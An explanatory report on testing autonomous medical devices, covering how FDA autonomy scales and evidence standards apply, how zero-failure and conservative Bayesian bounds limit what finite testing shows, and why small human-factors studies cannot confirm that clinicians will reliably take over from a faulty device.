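# Testing human supervision of autonomous medical devices, and proving safety for behaviour not fully specified in advance

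## Autonomous medical devices and what their makers must prove

A medical device is an instrument, machine, implant or piece of software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Examples include tongue depressors, infusion pumps and programs that interpret heart tracings. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) shows that whether a product is a device depends largely on its intended use. A language model that only helps a hospital with its paperwork is probably not a device, but the same model may well be one in a product for diagnosing patients.

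An autonomous medical device selects and carries out a clinical action, or issues a clinical decision, without a person deciding that step. With most devices a clinician makes that decision, as when a nurse reads a number on a monitor and chooses how to respond. Some definitions are broader. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA deputy office director, includes anything that performs tasks or makes decisions with "limited or no human intervention", and counts imaging software that only helps a doctor spot abnormalities. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of evidence, because a doctor who looks at a highlighted image still makes the decision herself.

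Three devices give an idea of the range.

In intensive care, a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed may get a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and a nurse adjusts the infusion rate as the pressure changes. A blood-pressure controller automates this adjustment. A sensor repeatedly measures the pressure, an algorithm compares it with the target a clinician has entered, and a pump changes the infusion rate accordingly. The controller is a closed-loop device, meaning that it measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts treatment to control it. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers these devices, which also include automatic insulin pumps and some ventilators and anaesthesia machines.

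IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, tests people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes. Software analyses the pictures and, without a specialist looking at them first, recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a phone app that talks with people who have type 2 diabetes and gives them insulin instructions under a plan their clinician has set.

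### Degrees of autonomy

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not binding and does not change policy. It covers generative devices, meaning medical devices whose function depends on a generative AI model, so that their inputs and outputs are open-ended, but its scale of autonomy works for other devices too. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) gives the scale's four degrees. Most of the examples below are the FDA's, taken from a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The blood-pressure controller is this report's addition.

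| Degree | What the software does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-directive information | Reports a finding and leaves the next step open | A score for cardiovascular risk |
| Action-directing information | Tells a person what to do | Advice to seek emergency care |
| Action under supervision | Acts while a clinician watches and can step in | A blood-pressure controller in intensive care |
| Full autonomy | Acts with no clinician supervising | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection |

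The FDA suggests that directing and merely informing may lie on a continuum, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A chatbot that opens with general information can become more directive with each turn of the conversation. Innolitics reports that the FDA still treats an instruction as an instruction when the maker adds "talk to your doctor", so a disclaimer does not move a product down the scale.

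There is also a wrinkle that matters for two of the three devices above. On this scale the eye test and the insulin adviser only direct action, since a person still has to book the appointment or inject the insulin. But nobody rereads the retinal photographs, and no clinician works out each insulin instruction. The judgement has passed to the software even though the hands are human, which is why the definition of an autonomous device has to cover decisions as well as actions. (The FDA's proposal pairs the degree of autonomy with a second scale, for how much harm a wrong output could do.)

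Surgical robotics has its own scale of autonomy, which runs from robot assistance through task automation and conditional autonomy to high-level autonomy. In *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-Assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures*, Pore, Li and colleagues (2023) found these general levels hard to apply to a particular job such as steering a catheter through a blood vessel. They define separate levels for navigation alone, based on who locates the target, plans the path and executes the movement. Devices outside surgery often have no single level of autonomy either, because one product may act alone on one task and wait for a person on the next.

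### Reasonable assurance and the routes to market

American law requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device meets the safety part of this standard when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended uses and conditions of use and with adequate directions and warnings. An FDA guidance on uncertainty in decisions under this standard describes effectiveness as clinically significant results in a significant portion of the intended patients. A maker therefore has to support a favourable balance of probabilities within the stated uses, and does not have to show that the device never fails.

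The code also excludes isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinion as evidence that a device is safe or effective, although the FDA may consider them when identifying devices whose safety or effectiveness is questionable.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and exempts most of the lowest class from review before sale. Three main routes lead to market for the rest:

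- In a 510(k) submission, which takes its name from a section of the statute, the maker shows that a low- to moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, the "predicate".
- A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. If it succeeds, the new device can serve as the predicate for later ones.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the maker has to show safety and effectiveness directly.

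The eye test took the De Novo route, while UpDoc went through 510(k) with an older insulin-dosing program as its predicate. Adding autonomy can change the route. Agler warns makers that a device in class II, the middle risk class, may need premarket approval once it acts on its own.

The European Union regulates medical devices under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires independent certification bodies, known as notified bodies, to assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for AI systems across many sectors. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) complained that European law dealt with the risks present when a device enters the market, although a device that learns may behave quite differently later.

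### Specification, verification and validation

Whatever the route, engineers produce much of the evidence in the same way. They write a specification, which lists the requirements the device must meet. Verification means checking that the device meets these requirements. Validation means checking that a device that meets them serves its users and patients in the conditions where they will use it.

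For a closed-loop device such as the blood-pressure controller, the FDA recommends specifying properties that include response time (how fast the pressure responds), settling time (how long it takes to settle near the target), overshoot (how far it goes past the target) and steady-state deviation (how far from the target it finally rests). The maker sets a numerical limit for each, such as an overshoot of no more than 10 millimetres of mercury, and verifies the controller by testing whether it meets those limits. The controller could pass every test and still fail validation, perhaps because nurses cannot tell from the screen whether it is in automatic or manual mode.

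All of this assumes that somebody can list the requirements in advance. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc is typical of ordinary practice. The reviewers accepted documents that trace each software function back to the intended use, and evidence of comprehensive testing across "anticipated use scenarios". Such tests can cover only what somebody has anticipated, because each test needs an expected result derived from a requirement that somebody has thought of.

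Lenz criticises the FDA's 2026 paper on this point. The agency acknowledges that generative devices produce varied outputs and may change continually, but it does not discuss how a maker should write the requirements from which pass marks would follow. Lenz thinks this question should arguably have come before any discussion of risk or assessment, which seems right, because a pass mark cannot be set without a requirement. The same difficulty arises well outside medicine. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined the AI Act and the regulation of online platforms, data protection and financial services. They argue that regulation allocates responsibility on the assumption that people can predict the risks of an activity and put controls in place, an assumption that autonomous systems weaken.

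Users are also part of what a maker must specify and validate. Human factors engineering is the study of what people can perceive, remember and do, and the design of the device, its instructions and its training to suit. According to the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), the aim is to maximise the likelihood that a new device will be safe and effective for its intended users, uses and surroundings. A use error is a user's action or failure to act that differs from what the maker expected, that caused or could have caused harm, and that was not solely the result of a fault in the device.

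That definition also depends on a list, this time of the tasks that the maker expects people to perform. With an autonomous device, omissions are hard to judge. If a nurse has not looked at the controller for twenty minutes, an observer has no specific action to identify as an error. Whether she made one depends on how often the maker expected her to look, and whether anybody wrote that down.

### Four sources of unspecified behaviour

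Unspecified behaviour is what a device does in situations its designers did not list. People often call it "emergent", but they use that word for at least four different things.

Even when engineers have written every line of a controller and can explain it, what the controller does still depends on the patient. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change from hour to hour as the illness changes, or when staff reposition the patient in bed or start another drug. The FDA tells makers to work out the range of this variation under normal and worst-case conditions, and its guidance gives two examples of how a fully written design can still have unexpected effects. In the first, a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour according to a fixed decision table. If a maker programs the same table into a device that updates more often, the device delivers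 a treatment that the study did not test. In the second, one loop controls a patient's blood pressure while another controls the depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so each loop may disturb the other, and a maker who tested them separately could miss this.

Learned functions raise a different problem. When a company trains software on example photographs, nobody writes the rule that leads from picture to result. The specification can set how often the eye test must be right across a population of patients, but it can't define how the software should interpret every unusual retina. Engineers therefore lack a description of how the function behaves between the cases they tried. Repeatability is mostly not a problem, since the FDA observes that non-generative models generally give the same answer for the same photograph, even when nobody can fully explain them. In its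 closed-loop guidance, the FDA avoided specific recommendations on machine learning and invited makers to discuss their designs and test plans with the agency.

Makers of generative devices cannot even list all the possible inputs in advance. The FDA gives the example of a chatbot that takes laboratory values, vital signs and a free-text description of the patient, and lists possible diagnoses from a combination that may never have come up during development. The same input can also produce different outputs on different occasions. More seriously for a regulator, the output can fall outside the device's intended use. For example, a program meant to summarise a consultation may hallucinate (generate false content) and add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, which is a function its maker did not intend it to perform. Often another company trained the underlying model and can alter it, so the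 device's behaviour may change after testing.

The remaining source is the people around the device. A nurse with a reliable controller at the bedside will turn to other patients, and hospitals buy such devices partly for that reason. The FDA warns that users can shift from an active to a passive role, understand the patient's state less well, and in time lose the skill needed to take over. Related risks are automation bias (believing an automated output without checking it) and complacency (monitoring less carefully because the device seems reliable). The agency concedes that makers cannot always predict such errors until people use the device in realistic conditions. It recommends that makers who run clinical studies record how users respond to faults.

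One product can have all four problems, but each requires different evidence. A maker that tests a controller on a thousand simulated patients may learn a lot about how it handles unusual bodies, but nothing about what happens when a nurse stops watching it.

### Two questions for the maker

Makers of autonomous devices must therefore show that the user can supervise the device, which means noticing when it is acting wrongly or reaching its limits, and stopping it, overriding it or replacing its action in time. They must also show that the device is safe when it behaves in ways that nobody specified in advance.

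The answers to these questions depend on each other, because a maker who cannot list everything a device might do will naturally point to the human supervisor as the safeguard. But Agler warns that an autonomous device's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it, and that users who interact less with a device may lose track of what it is doing. Reed and colleagues see a similar risk even where software only recommends and a person makes the final decision, because the person may eventually start rubber-stamping the recommendations. The question of supervision hardly arises for the eye test, because nobody checks individual results. The case for that device has to rest on evidence about the software and how clinics use it.

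## Why finite testing cannot cover behaviour nobody listed

A maker can look for unlisted behaviour by running the device on cases drawn at random from real use and counting how often it fails. Unlike scripted testing, this doesn't require anyone to predict the failures, because unforeseen situations turn up in a random sample about as often as they do in practice. The drawback is that it takes many cases.

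### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a device completes n trials without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero. For example, a device that fails once in 500 cases has about a four in five chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. It is therefore more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of n trials without a failure.

Let p be the probability that the device fails in any one trial. It succeeds in one trial with probability 1 − p, and in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

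(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. This limit is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate compatible, at a stated confidence, with having seen no failures. Doctors call the 3/n approximation the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
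| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series. Eypasch thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

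The 95% means that a device with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying below the limit. The limit is a worst case and a poor estimate of the actual rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate. For 50 patients without a complication, that gives 0.8%, against 6% from the rule of three. Their estimate is fairer when a hospital compares two procedures, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a device has good reason to consider the worst case.

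*Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020), an FDA document that is still a draft, recommends 99.999% reliability at 95% confidence for injectors used in emergencies such as a severe allergic reaction. That failure rate is as low as the one in the last row of the table. Instead of firing 300,000 injectors, the maker can draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failed injection back to basic events such as a bent needle or a cap that will not come off, and supply data on each event. Many of these data are measurements, which carry more information than a pass or a fail. If the force needed to start the injection always falls far inside its limit, a modest sample can support the claim that it will very rarely fall outside, provided the assumed statistical distribution also holds for extreme values. The FDA also wants the maker to check whether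 the events are independent or share a cause.

This shortcut depends on knowing the ways an injector can fail. The tree has no branch for a chatbot misjudging a question nobody foresaw, so the chatbot's maker has to go back to counting test results.

### Four assumptions

The zero-failure bound holds only if the trials are independent, the test cases have the same mix as those in real use, the device stays the same, and somebody recognises every failure. Unspecified behaviour makes all four conditions harder to meet.

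The bound on the failure rate depends on how many independent trials were run. Suppose a maker runs a blood-pressure controller for 3,000 hours, 100 hours on each of 30 patients, without a failure. If failures occur at random from hour to hour, this is 3,000 trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 per hour. But if failures depend on the patient, perhaps because some people's blood vessels barely respond to the drug, the maker has closer to 30 trials, and the controller could be unable to handle almost 1 patient in 10. Testing a chatbot with a thousand rewordings of one question has the same weakness.

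Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model test results with a parameter for the probability that one failure follows another. At its extreme, the first result determines all the later ones, and a system that fails slightly more often than 1 time in 10,000 still has a probability of about 0.9999 of passing every test. That probability is the same for any number of tests, so running more of them adds no evidence.

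The mix of cases matters because the same software can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. The maker of an eye test can at least try it on photographs from the clinics that will use it. With a generative device, the maker has to guess what people will type, and that will change once people learn how the device responds.

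Even a representative sample contains few unusual patients. Among 3,000 cases, a condition that affects 1 patient in 1,000 will appear about three times. Three clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in those patients. The device could therefore meet its overall target of 1 in 1,000 and still fail most patients with that condition.

Testing also counts only the failures that somebody notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harms, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the people checking a device catch only half of its failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Checkers are likely to do worse on unspecified behaviour, because they have no written requirement to compare it with. An insulin instruction can look sensible to a reviewer who does not realise that something the patient said three messages earlier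 should have changed it.

Automation helps only partly with this. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and observed that cheap computing had made enormous simulated test runs possible. Much of the doubt then concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", the component that judges whether each answer is right.

### Why an update weakens earlier trials

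The remaining assumption is that the device does not change. Trials of the old version count for the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, which is hard to establish for software. A mechanical engineer who thickens a bracket can usually work out what else the change will affect. But a small edit to software can alter what happens in a situation that seems unrelated, and retraining a model can change its answers on inputs that had nothing to do with the reason for retraining.

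Suppose a maker has bounded a device's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and is 99% sure that an update does no damage. If a damaging update would make the device fail 1 time in 10, the remaining 1% chance adds roughly 1 in 1,000 to the expected failure rate, as much as the original bound. The 1 in 10 figure is arbitrary, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit. They cited evidence from some large systems that, after a long history of repairs, the next repair is as likely to make the software worse as better.

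Makers can rerun the old cases on the new version. This works quite well for the eye test, because the stored photographs are the same whatever the software concludes. It works badly for the blood-pressure controller, because the recorded pressures were responses to the old version's doses. The new version would have given different doses and so produced different pressures.

Another approach is to argue that the new version is probably at least as good as the old one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies how much confidence an assessor may then carry over from the old version to the new, but the claim of improvement needs its own evidence.

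A maker who finds and fixes a failure can either restart the count at zero or keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. The second option is more cautious, according to an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that Salako and Muhammad (2025) recall in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

### Very low failure rates

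Aviation engineers met these limits long ago because some of their reliability targets are extreme. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

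The two NASA researchers then examined the usual ways around this problem, including extrapolation. Engineers find and fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a fitted curve predicts the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to six programs from an earlier experiment. They calculated that finding just the last bug before each curve reached the target would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

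A maker can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program handled a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. At these rates, a maker cannot establish independence by testing either, because it would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which is as rare as the system failure it set out to measure.

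Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. If she starts with no knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has, for her, an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. She would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program even odds of surviving another billion.

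They also asked whether other kinds of evidence could fill the gap. If a company's development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an assessor who knew nothing about the method beforehand should still give the next project a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may not match the world, which is a serious limitation for unspecified behaviour.

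Reliability targets are much lower in medicine. Nobody requires a blood-pressure controller to fail less than once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini remarked that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce risk, because the human activity it replaces goes wrong fairly often. In 2011 they also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be shown, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They had set none, and thought that what a maker can show depends on the system and the evidence.

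Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the one-in-a-billion target would take only 16 days. The eye test comes fairly close to this exception, since software can work through an archive of photographs far faster than patients arrive. Specialists would still have to establish the right answer for each photograph, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking answers often takes longer than running the program. Trials of the blood-pressure controller on real patients cannot be sped up in this way, because each patient responds over hours.

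### Conservative Bayesian inference

Makers usually know something about a device before testing it, and it seems wasteful to ignore that knowledge, but their prior belief largely decides the answer when the target is strict and the test is short. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. That person more or less has to believe the claim before testing begins.

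*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which restricts this freedom. The assessor states only as much as she can defend, for example that she is 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many complete prior distributions fit such a statement. The method uses the one least favourable to the device to calculate how much confidence would remain after the test results.

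In a simple version, the assessor gives a probability θ that the device has no fault of the relevant kind, and commits herself to nothing else. She wants to rule out failure rates above b. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability just above b, where the device is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After n clean trials, her confidence that the rate is no higher than b is

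θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, she needs about 750 clean trials if θ is 0.9, about 2,940 if θ is 0.5 and about 5,140 if θ is 0.1. Strong prior evidence cuts the number of trials to about a quarter of what the rule of three requires, while weak evidence raises it above that requirement.

Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of trials needed. Salako and Muhammad start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, 4,602 trials without a failure give 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. They then suppose that the assessor accepts only the probabilities this prior gives to three broad ranges, and assume the worst within each. The number of failure-free trials needed rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges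 begin and end. A single failure raises the total to between 52,000 and 63,000. For some vaguer priors, no number of later successes is enough after one failure.

Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor who thought there was a 5% chance that test results were positively correlated. Her conservative confidence in the system rose with the first failure-free results, peaked, and then fell towards zero as more came in. The fall makes some sense, because even a good device that fails once in 20,000 cases should have failed at least once in a million. If it never did, the more likely explanation may be that the tests were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures.

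Salako and Zhao say the prior can rest on formal analysis of the code, the record of similar systems and improvements in how engineers develop software. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and in 2011 they were dismayed that engineers still could not agree what failure rate to infer from compliance with IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, which is a reason to keep θ modest.

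Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is evidence that software may contain no faults, rather than direct evidence for any particular low failure rate. This reasoning suits a controller whose code engineers wrote by hand and can analyse, but not a learned function such as the eye test, which everyone expects to be wrong sometimes, so that θ is close to zero. The prior for such a device has to come from measured performance on similar devices and patients, and that record is still short for generative devices such as UpDoc.

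### The device and its supervisor together

A maker can also reduce harm by having a person ready to take over. Suppose the blood-pressure controller enters an unsafe state in 1 of 1,000 sessions, and the nurse misses the takeover in 1 of 10 of those. Harm then occurs in

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 of sessions.

This calculation is appealing because it requires fewer supervised sessions. Showing a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 directly would take about 30,000 supervised sessions without harm. Bounding the device's own failures at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and the maker can measure takeovers in a simulator, where staff can create unsafe states whenever they like.

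The multiplication is exact, even if the device and the nurse do not fail independently, as long as the 1 in 10 is the nurse's miss rate for the unsafe states that really occur, under the conditions in which they occur. The result can be wrong if the maker measures the miss rate some other way. Suppose the controller fails in every simulated session, and the participants, who know that a failure is coming, watch the screen closely and miss 1 in 10. On the ward, a nurse may go through hundreds of uneventful sessions before the controller fails, and people tend to miss rare failures more often than frequent ones. If she misses half of the failures, harm occurs in 1 of 2,000 sessions, five times as often as the maker calculated.

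The choice of failures to simulate can mislead in a similar way. Littlewood and Strigini explained that separately written programs tend to fail together partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Likewise, some situations are hard for both a device and its supervisor. A pressure sensor that reads too high will mislead both the controller and the nurse who looks at the same reading. If a quarter of unsafe states are of this kind, and the nurse misses all of these and still 1 in 10 of the rest, she misses about 1 in 3 overall and harm occurs in roughly 1 of 3,100 sessions. A simulator test that included only obvious faults would not have revealed this higher miss rate.

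A clinical trial may not reveal the error either. In a trial of 500 sessions, the chance of seeing no harm is 95% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 sessions, and still 78% if it is 1 in 2,000. Butler and Finelli described the same problem with two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century-long test would most likely record no joint failure, and the engineers would be tempted to conclude that the programs were independent.

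The miss rate is also statistically uncertain. If all 15 people in a simulated-use test, a common number, take over in time, the result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%. Multiplying this upper limit by the upper limit for the device compounds the pessimism of the two estimates, as Quigley and colleagues point out, so the product is hard to interpret as a 95% limit. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 10 takes 29 tests without a miss, each with a different person because a person can be surprised only once.

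## The standard human factors test and what it can show

Device makers often test 15 people because the FDA recommends at least that many for each distinct group of users. The recommendation is part of a 2016 FDA document that sets out a method for checking whether people can use a device without making errors that cause serious harm. The FDA revised the document in August 2026, but according to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision mostly changed definitions and paperwork and left the method largely the same.

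The method covers the user interface, which the FDA defines broadly. A blood-pressure controller's interface includes its screen, buttons and alarms, as well as its packaging, manual, training and logic of operation. Risk analysts normally combine the severity of a harm with its probability. For use errors, the FDA prefers to judge risk by severity, because the probability is very hard to determine and many errors become apparent only when someone watches people use the device. A maker can therefore complete the process without estimating how often users will fail.

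### From users to critical tasks

The maker begins by describing the users, the places where they will use the device, and the interface. The controller's users might be intensive-care nurses with varying experience, working in a noisy room where other machines also sound alarms. UpDoc's users are patients, and the FDA points out that diabetes can damage the eyes and nerves, so some may struggle to read a screen.

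Next, the maker breaks the use of the device into tasks. The FDA's example is a home blood glucose meter with seven tasks, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. For each task, a team asks what errors users might make, why, and how much harm could follow. The team can ask how each action could go wrong (failure mode and effects analysis) or work backwards from a hazard to its possible causes (fault tree analysis). It also searches complaints, recalls and the FDA's database of adverse events for problems with similar devices.

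From this work comes the list of critical tasks, the ones that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. Stopping the controller when its pressure reading is wrong would clearly qualify. Noticing that the reading is wrong should qualify too, although a team could easily leave it out because the nurse doesn't press anything. (The glucose meter's list does include mental steps, such as interpreting the number.)

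Analysts often fail to anticipate use errors, so the FDA recommends early tests as well as analysis. In these tests, called formative evaluations, people try mock-ups or prototypes and may think aloud as they go. The manufacturer then redesigns the device to remove the hazards found and tests it again. The FDA prefers design changes first, then protective measures such as interlocks and alerts, and finally warnings and training, because people forget them.

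One of the FDA's examples of a design change is to automate a function that users tend to get wrong. Automating the drug infusion removes the nurse's errors in setting the rate, but it also gives her a new critical task, noticing when the controller has set it wrongly.

### The validation test

Once the design is final, the maker runs the human factors validation test. Representative users perform every critical task with the interface, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. For the controller, this could mean a simulated intensive-care room with a manikin in the bed, other alarms sounding and other work for the users to do.

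The FDA gives detailed advice on keeping the test realistic and unbiased. The maker's own employees should not take part, except in rare cases. Participants receive the same training as real users, then wait perhaps an hour before the test, or a day or more where forgetting is a risk. They do not think aloud, because people do not do so on a ward, and the facilitator does not help them. The maker defines success on each task beforehand and measures speed only on tasks already identified as time-critical. A takeover is time-critical, so the maker has to decide in advance how many seconds the nurse has, based on how quickly a wrong dose could hurt the patient.

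Observers record errors, hesitation, repeated attempts and close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers before it would have caused harm. Some critical knowledge, such as what a warning means, doesn't show in behaviour, so the maker tests it with open questions. Afterwards an interviewer goes through every error with the participant, who may not have noticed it.

The maker then looks for the root cause of each problem. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line without first disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the on-screen options confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The maker redesigns the screen, and in a new test nobody makes the mistake. In another example, several people testing a meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning,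 but say "that's just not how I do it". A new design would probably not change their behaviour, and the FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because the meter's benefits outweigh it.

In a third example, which is closer to the problem of supervision, a user ignores a warning that the device is overheating because it has given repeated false alarms. A test participant who is new to the device won't have had that experience unless the maker builds false alarms into the test.

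If serious errors persist, the maker has to show that no practical change would reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. It cannot simply promise better training or a fix in the next version.

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering, describes a similar process and calls the final test a summative evaluation. It lets the maker limit that evaluation to the most severe hazardous scenarios, while the FDA wants every critical task included. The standard sets no number of participants, but a companion technical report, IEC TR 62366-2, recommends at least 15. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* followed this advice, with five medical staff in an early test and 23 nurses in the final one.

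### Why 15 participants

The FDA took its number from a study of ordinary software. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, wanted to check the common belief that five people are enough for a usability test. Sixty people, with varying experience of computers and of the program itself, tried the same software. Faulkner then drew random groups from the 60 and calculated what share of all the known problems each group had found. The FDA reprints the results for 100 groups of each size:

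| People in the group | Problems found by the worst group | Problems found on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Testing 30 people instead of 15 raises the average share of usability problems found by less than two percentage points. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum but warns that some types of device may need more.

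These are percentages of the problems that the 60 people ran into. A problem that affects 1 user in 100 would have a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60, and the total would then omit it. The percentages also give a confusing icon the same weight as a missed alarm. And they describe one program, while problems in other products may be harder to find. The FDA acknowledges much of this. Published estimates of sample size assume that every participant is equally likely to meet a problem, that this likelihood is known, and that problems occur independently. The agency writes that "none of these assumptions reflects the real world".

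Makers and researchers can still mistake the figures for a general law. *Human factors validation study of an artificial neural network‑based preoperative decision‑support tool* concerns software that helps doctors judge whether breast cancer has reached the lymph nodes. It justifies its sample size by citing the FDA for the claim that 20 participants find at least 95% of usability problems. But Faulkner's result came from a different program and cannot show how many of this software's problems 20 cancer doctors would find.

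IEC TR 62366-2 uses a simple probability calculation instead. If a share p of users would run into a problem, the chance that at least one of n participants does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The report's example is a problem that affects a quarter of users, but the result changes a great deal for rarer ones:

| Users affected by the problem | Chance of seeing it with 5 participants | With 15 | With 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
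| 25% | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

### Fifteen nurses and a takeover

If 10% of nurses would fail to take over in time when the controller misreads the patient's pressure, the chance that all 15 participants in a test succeed is 0.9^15, or about 21%.

A maker who gets that perfect result doesn't know the true failure rate and has only the zero-failure bound of about 18%. If one nurse fails, the bound rises to 28%. To lower it to 5%, the maker would need to test 59 nurses without a failure.

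Repeated testing makes a perfect result more likely to occur by chance. A maker whose test goes badly will redesign the device and test it with 15 new nurses. If the redesigns achieve nothing and 10% of nurses would still fail, the chance that all 15 pass in at least one of three rounds is about 50%. A clean last round is therefore weak evidence, unless the maker can explain what caused the earlier failures and why the new design prevents them.

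The FDA would not dispute this arithmetic, since it describes the validation test as mainly qualitative. The test is meant to find the part of the interface behind each error so that the maker can improve it, not to measure how often errors occur or compare the result with a numerical pass mark. According to slides from the US National Academies, makers had set themselves targets, such as 90% of first-time users programming an infusion pump in under five minutes, and then reported beating them without explaining the risk from the failures they had seen. The FDA had good reason to reject this, since the failures among the other 10% may include one that kills somebody.

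The qualitative approach also provides more information from 15 people than a count of passes and failures would. Suppose 10% of nurses would fail the takeover, and another 10% would succeed only after visible confusion or would complain about the screen afterwards. Looking for all of these signs, rather than failures alone, reduces the chance of missing the problem among 15 nurses from 21% to less than 4%.

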